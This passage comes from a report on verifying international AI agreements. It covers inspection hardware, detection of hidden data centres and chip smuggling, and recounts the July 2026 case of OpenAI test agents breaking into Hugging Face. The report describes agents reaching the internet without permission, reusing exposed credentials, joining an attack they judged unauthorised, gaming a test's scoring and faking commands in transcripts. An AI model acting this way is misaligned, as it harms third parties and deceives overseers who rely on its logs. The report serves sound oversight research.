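3. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes.
4. Each set repeats the work. A small, simple computer gives the model and the input to a faster machine but withholds the answer that the operator declared, so the faster machine can't just copy it.
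5. Software checks whether the work complied with the rules, for example whether it was training and whether the model was an approved one.
6. If all the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. The confidential data never does.

If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the cause may be a false statement or a technical fault. If the computers disagree with one another, no verdict is released from the room and an investigation begins.

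Random sampling is powerful because a cheat has to escape every check:

chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of records checked)

If one record in 100,000 is false, 300,000 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so it would probably detect cheating on that scale within hours. Even a lower chance of detection might deter a government if that chance, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain.

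Accidental faults are harder to deal with. If hardware errors made one honest record in a million fail its check, a system that checked five million records a day would raise five false alarms. A cheat could also blame violations on faults, but an inspector who treated every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the usual faults beforehand and agree on how to investigate, but leaves the procedure to the negotiators.

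Sampling also can't reveal hidden work that leaves no trace in the records. One remedy is to fill a machine's unused memory with random data, leaving no room for a secret model, and then request randomly chosen parts of that data under a tight deadline. The deadline is meant to catch an operator who has moved the data to a disk, which responds more slowly. Wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for their main memory and hours for their disks.

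The design works better for clusters that run models for customers than for clusters that train models. An inspector can draw a boundary around a few hundred chips running a model and record the modest traffic that crosses it. Chips used for training exchange far more data, so the inspector might have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or sample much faster connections inside it.

### How much of the equipment exists

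| Equipment or method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Devices that copy and timestamp network traffic | In commercial use; the operator of Frankfurt's stock exchange installed 60 |
| Gateway that removes hidden messages from traffic | University prototype, which both sides would have to trust |
| Cankaya and colleagues' complete gateway | Simulated in software; no device built |
| Filling memory with random data | Early experiments |
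| Sealed room with three sets of computers | Described only |

The software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical connection at the edge of a data centre. Dedicated hardware would be much faster, and the university prototype has already reached the necessary speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

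A full system would cost more, but still little compared with the data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it would take several billion dollars for the initial equipment, plus 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). His group thinks the technology would take one or two years to prepare. That seems optimistic, because the equipment has to withstand attacks by two hostile governments and nobody has yet built the central component.

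### Looking for buildings, heat and power

None of this equipment helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The physical signs of such a site depend mainly on its size. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server but not the cooling. Nvidia's newer B200 draws about 1.8 kilowatts on the same basis, but Epoch AI counts it as roughly two and a half H100s, so a B200 site with the same computing power would need only about 72 megawatts.

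Nearly all this electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment reveals the data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what an observer would see at data centres of different sizes. The table combines its descriptions with the training times at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s | Power before cooling | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations | What is visible outside |
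|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 79 years | 289 days | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. Joshua Clymer tested this idea with a program that classifies satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that capacity.

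Satellites can therefore help enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a site too small to spot by satellite would need most of a year or longer to reach it. They are of little use in enforcing the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10^24 operations, which 1,000 chips could exceed in about a month.

As with scans of public models, false alarms would add up. A program that wrongly flagged one commercial building in a thousand would give inspectors 1,000 false alarms to check for every million buildings scanned. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but the country under suspicion can close its airspace.

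Electricity records could shorten the list. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a shop. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mining sites. A 1-megawatt site would be even harder to pick out. Getting the records also depends on the power company's cooperation, and a government could generate its own electricity. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

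All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider 100,000 chips difficult to conceal but don't rule out concealment, and they are less confident about 10,000. They give ratings rather than probabilities and don't estimate how long a search would take. Their figure of 10,000 chips for an unconcealed site comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

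A cheat might also build underground, where methods that detect excavation may not distinguish a data centre from a tunnel or bunker, or underwater, where the sea would carry away the heat without cooling towers. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater sites large enough for frontier training, and nobody had seriously studied how to detect them.

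### Counting and tracing chips

Inspectors can also look for data centres by tracing where chips went. Nearly all new chips depend on TSMC and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so a register could be used to track them from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of a single hidden cluster, but it is too high to be reassuring.

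Even when the owners of chips are known, the locations may not be. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips, partly because it looked for just the largest sites. If a government and its companies were cheating together, a correct list of owners wouldn't reveal where the chips were.

Smuggling gives some idea of how well chip controls work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total.

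Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In another, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of 50,000 is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

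Epoch AI estimated the number of unnoticed cases by assuming that known cases made up between 10% and 80% of the total, most likely about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of resellers in China, had a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are wide.

Public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The group also used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Gregory C. Allen told a congressional committee in written testimony that smuggling networks were using increasingly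 sophisticated techniques to avoid detection.

American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some AI chip shipments they considered suspicious, as OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported in August 2025. This can expose a smuggling route, but it is impractical for tracking millions of chips.

The built-in location checks that Rahman recommends would cover more of them. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A server in Malaysia could therefore confirm that a chip hadn't gone to China, but it couldn't show whether the chip was in a declared data centre or a nearby warehouse. Anyone hiding chips would also choose older ones, which lack the feature.

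### People who know about a secret site

Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a site if more people know about it. If each of those people has a 1% chance of reporting the site in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. Small sites, which are already harder to detect in satellite images, are therefore also harder to detect through informants.

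The 1% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how loyal people were and what happened to those who talked. A government could choose its staff carefully, tell most of them nothing about the purpose of the work, and threaten their families. For this reason, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, though they consider them simple and ready to use. International inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

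Intelligence agencies can recruit spies and intercept messages without the target country's permission. But an agency that has found a secret site may not want to reveal how, and other governments would then have to trust its claim. Many would remember the confident and mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. An agreement that allowed inspections at short notice would help, since inspectors could visit the site without seeing the original intelligence.

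### Could a large project stay secret?

Kokotajlo believes a secret project couldn't keep up with public ones. He says about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare. In July 2026 his group published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to put their chips in sites that both countries could inspect. Scott Alexander helped write the plan, and his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the group's estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

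Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful. They divide enforcement into controlling new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones, and conclude that the search for hidden ones will fail first. New chips come from a few factories, and an inspector can monitor a small known site as well as a large one. But the smaller a hidden site can be, the harder it is to distinguish from other buildings.

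Much of the disagreement depends on whether one measures a secret project against the rest of the world or by what it could train. A project with 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would be small compared with the rest of the world, but its roughly 300,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under ten days. A government that only wanted to stay ahead of a rival could tolerate such a project for years. If 10^26 operations were enough to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the same project would defeat the agreement almost immediately.

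The smuggling estimates also make 98.5% look ambitious. Smugglers appear to have moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China, twice the share that the AI Futures Project expects to remain hidden. The project would reply that Plan A requires both governments to cooperate in the search, whereas China has had no reason to help enforce American export rules. Smugglers also scatter chips among many buyers, so training a frontier model would require gathering large numbers of them or connecting them over the internet.

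Falling compute needs are a more serious threat, as both sides acknowledge. If the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold a year, as Seferis and Fist expect, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 1,100 in two years. Its power demand would fall from 13 megawatts, a size satellites can usually detect, to 1.4 megawatts, which they usually miss. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a project using the newest chips would need only about 0.6 megawatts. Alexander accepts that once university-scale equipment can train a dangerous model, rival countries will no longer be able to verify an agreement of this kind.

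Ordinary consumer devices are less of a concern, because no government could secretly use enough of them to train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate from Plan A that training one such model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason to act early. If inspectors could control every new chip from the day an agreement began, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, among those that already existed. That search would be easiest while a dangerous model still needed a large site. Each year of delay would add to the stock of untracked chips and reduce the number of chips needed to cheat.

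## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the model nobody could name

Inspectors look for hidden chips and buildings to find a dangerous project before it does harm. After an attack, investigators have plenty of evidence of what a model did, but may not know which model it was or who was running it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face and the model's developer have published accounts.

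### What Hugging Face saw

An intruder reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026). The language model that Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts connected several signals that pointed to a break-in. Staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would usually take days.

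They concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. The log recorded thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and a control channel that kept moving between public services. The 17,000 actions over three days averaged about four a minute. Speed alone would prove little, because an ordinary script can work faster, but the software also looked to Hugging Face like a security-research harness, a program that gives a model tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computers.

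That was a good guess, as the agents were taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's guess about the model was less accurate. It suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model without restrictions. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards for the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. An investigator today would have to consider a laboratory's own test as a possible explanation.

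For its investigation, Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. It describes several warnings before the attack and one afterwards.

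| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call responders advised that the test need not stop |
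| 5 July | An alert after a shared internal service failed | Staff found a serious compromise, took the service offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that it connected with Hugging Face | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual requests involving access rights | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
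| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | The two companies connected their investigations |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and eight days after the attack ended.

The alert on 19 July concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own research systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its staff came across the connection to Hugging Face while investigating those attacks. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what they had done.

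OpenAI accepts that it missed chances to act. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post it published the same day, says they "should have".

The blog post also says OpenAI's current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That system did not cover the tests involved. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour with hindsight. The next incident will be harder to catch if the agents do something unfamiliar.

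Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so they can't confirm what its staff noticed or when. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

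### How the two investigations met

The agents had kept files in an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion on its systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the incident.

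The matching credentials were suggestive but not conclusive, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation: the network name of an internal OpenAI service and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker is unlikely to have left all three traces.

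The three traces identified accounts and machines, and so pointed to the organisation running the agents. OpenAI could then work out from its own records which models had been involved. None of the traces came from the model's style or abilities.

The extent of the attack took longer to establish. The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data the agents had accessed or how long they had been inside. The technical report supplied much of this information five weeks after the first announcement.

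### The activity in May

An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs of earlier activity. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that, starting on 13 May, agents compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and mapped parts of the company's network. Researchers who reviewed the findings considered them consistent with reconnaissance. OpenAI confirmed that it had looked at the findings and then privately notified Hugging Face.

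OpenAI's technical report had already covered some activity from May. On 13 May an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file missing from its task. On 26 May other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository and set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI regards this activity as unrelated to the July attack, and Cross reports no direct evidence of a link.

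Even if the two episodes are separate, the May findings suggest that the five-day figure gives too favourable a picture. Hugging Face quickly noticed a large attack on its production systems, but the fuller account of what OpenAI's agents had done on its platform in May emerged only in September.

Other outsiders have added to the record. Fortune (2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff found agents searching the open web for exposed keys and reusing them. Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective, a research group, said the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period the group first described. People outside the developer can study the traces that agents leave on public websites, but only if they think to look for them.

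### Would a register have listed the model?

How the tools in earlier sections would have performed is a matter of reasoning, not of record.

Most registers leave out models in internal testing, so they would not have listed the research model. A size-based rule that covered internal models would probably have included it, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

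Keeping a register of internal models up to date would be difficult. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models. Six days later they found another version still running. A different internal model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, produced some of the activity on 19 July. If the developer's own staff could overlook a version during an emergency, a register entry that the company updates twice a year would not reliably show what it is running.

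Even from a perfect registry entry, Hugging Face would have learned only that OpenAI had one more model that might be responsible. Its staff could not have matched the intruder to a technical description, because they had no weights to hash or layers to count.

Incident-reporting rules would not have shortened the wait either, even where they cover internal models, because the deadline starts only once the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection a day after making it, well within New York's 72-hour limit.

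An internal register could still help the developer. A responder who receives an alert needs to know which models are running, what they can reach and who has the authority to stop them. OpenAI says it is building tools that let staff find and halt tests by type of work, agent or task.

### Could a fingerprint have named it?

Nobody outside OpenAI had reference answers from the research model, and Hugging Face had no chance to question the intruder. The company had only a log of commands, which depend heavily on the task and the tools.

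GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a better candidate, because anyone could buy access to it and some of the agents in the attack ran on it. Even if Hugging Face had separated those agents' commands from the rest and matched them to the model, it would still have had to find out who was using it. A match would also have fitted its existing theory that a criminal had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, and might have made investigators more confident in the wrong explanation.

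The research model's commands might have produced "no match", or a weak match to GPT-5.6 Sol if the two models behaved alike. Neither result would have distinguished a secret OpenAI model from a customised open-weight model on a criminal's server. Attribution requires identifying both the model and its operator, and a fingerprint identifies only the model.

The stolen data was probably a better clue. The agents downloaded a private file from CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, while taking a related test called ExploitGym. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all helped run ExploitGym on their models for a paper published in May.

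An investigator who recognised that the intruder was collecting material about such tests would have had a possible motive and three obvious companies to ask. The choice of files would not have been proof, since a criminal might want the same files to train a model. It is also unclear when Hugging Face's staff realised which datasets the intruder had taken.

### What could have shortened the five days

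A list of emergency contacts would not have been enough. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, three days before they made the connection. But OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, so neither company had a reason to compare the details that later matched.

Sharing technical traces of the intrusion could have saved the most time. Hugging Face's first disclosure gave no network names, account names or other traces that another company could look up. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which includes examples of the commands, appeared on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward. If on 16 July Hugging Face had privately sent every leading developer the storage account and the network names it had found, OpenAI's staff would probably have recognised the name of their own service, perhaps within hours.

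This assumes that Hugging Face had already extracted those details from its log, but the published accounts don't give the date it did so. It also assumes that developers would search their records whenever a victim asked. They would need to look for rare traces, such as a particular account, because thousands of innocent people may use the same public relay. Victims would have to share the information confidentially, since publishing it could warn a human attacker or expose other people's credentials.

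According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. With such a log, the staff who handled the alerts of 27 June and 5 July might have seen the smaller incidents observed in late May and stopped the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face.

Agent identifiers are a more ambitious idea. Each agent would attach a label to its requests, ideally with a cryptographic signature, so that websites could see who was operating it. This should work for a shopping assistant whose operator wants websites to trust it. It would probably have failed here, because the agents were not supposed to have internet access and sent much of their traffic through other people's accounts and services. A service that relays an agent's requests might not pass on the agent's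 label.

Many ordinary users of Hugging Face run scripts without labels, so websites that treat unlabelled automated traffic with suspicion would also suspect them. In this case the name of OpenAI's internal service served as an accidental identifier because the agents had not removed it.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

A much smaller incident took longer to come to light. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The company disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

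Nobody in Philadelphia had a reason to raise the alarm, because a police website receives false and useless tips from people all the time. Hugging Face, by contrast, could see damage to its systems. A single message is also far too little text for a reliable fingerprint. Haiku 4.5 was on general sale, so a register could have listed it correctly without giving the police any reason to connect it with the tip.

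The two cases suggest that the delay depends mainly on how soon somebody notices a problem. When the victim can't tell that anything is wrong, the developer has to search its own records without being asked. Anthropic's search took two months to produce an answer for the police. If Anthropic hadn't looked, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam folder.

### Was the model "rogue"?

Newspapers called OpenAI's agents rogue, and some experts objected. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward thought the agent had cheated on a test rather than rebelled.

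Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended. He does not think the model had developed malicious goals, but he disagrees that it simply did as it was told, because breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

METR's findings partly support each of them. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would be scored, which fits Woodward's account of cheating. Yet agents joined the attack even though they recognised it went beyond their assigned tasks. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized", and of others that refused to take part for ethical reasons.

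If a rogue model is one acting outside the control of whoever is responsible for it, these models qualify regardless of their motives, because OpenAI had not authorised them to be inside Hugging Face and did not know they were there. Under this definition, OpenAI is still responsible for them. Knowing a motive can still help investigators. Hugging Face reported a crime to the police, but there was no human attacker for detectives to find.

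### A model on somebody else's machines

The agents ran commands on other companies' computers, but the models behind them stayed on OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore end the tests, restrict access to the weights, and read the agents' messages and reasoning. It identified the responsible models from its own records.

Those records were not entirely safe from the agents. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found that agents had made it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Investigators who depend on a developer's records need at least one copy that the model can't change, preferably made outside the sandbox.

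If a model had copied its weights to a rented server, OpenAI might have no such records to search, and the copy would keep running even if OpenAI stopped its own tests. Investigators would have to rely on internet scans, which can miss a server that accepts no outside connections, or on the records of cloud companies and later victims. A fingerprint might be more useful than it was in July, because the developer would have the original model for comparison, but somebody would first have to find the server or get responses from the copy.

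RAND, an American research institute, considered an extreme version of this problem in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The study examines three responses to an AI that has spread across the world's computers:

- releasing specialised software to hunt down the AI or compete with it for computing power;
- shutting down the internet;
- detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics.

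It concludes that none of these is a dependable solution. Software that hunts the AI would have to find the copies, and might itself become hard to control. Governments could attempt the other two without knowing which machines were running the AI, but doing so would cause enormous damage to everyone else's machines.
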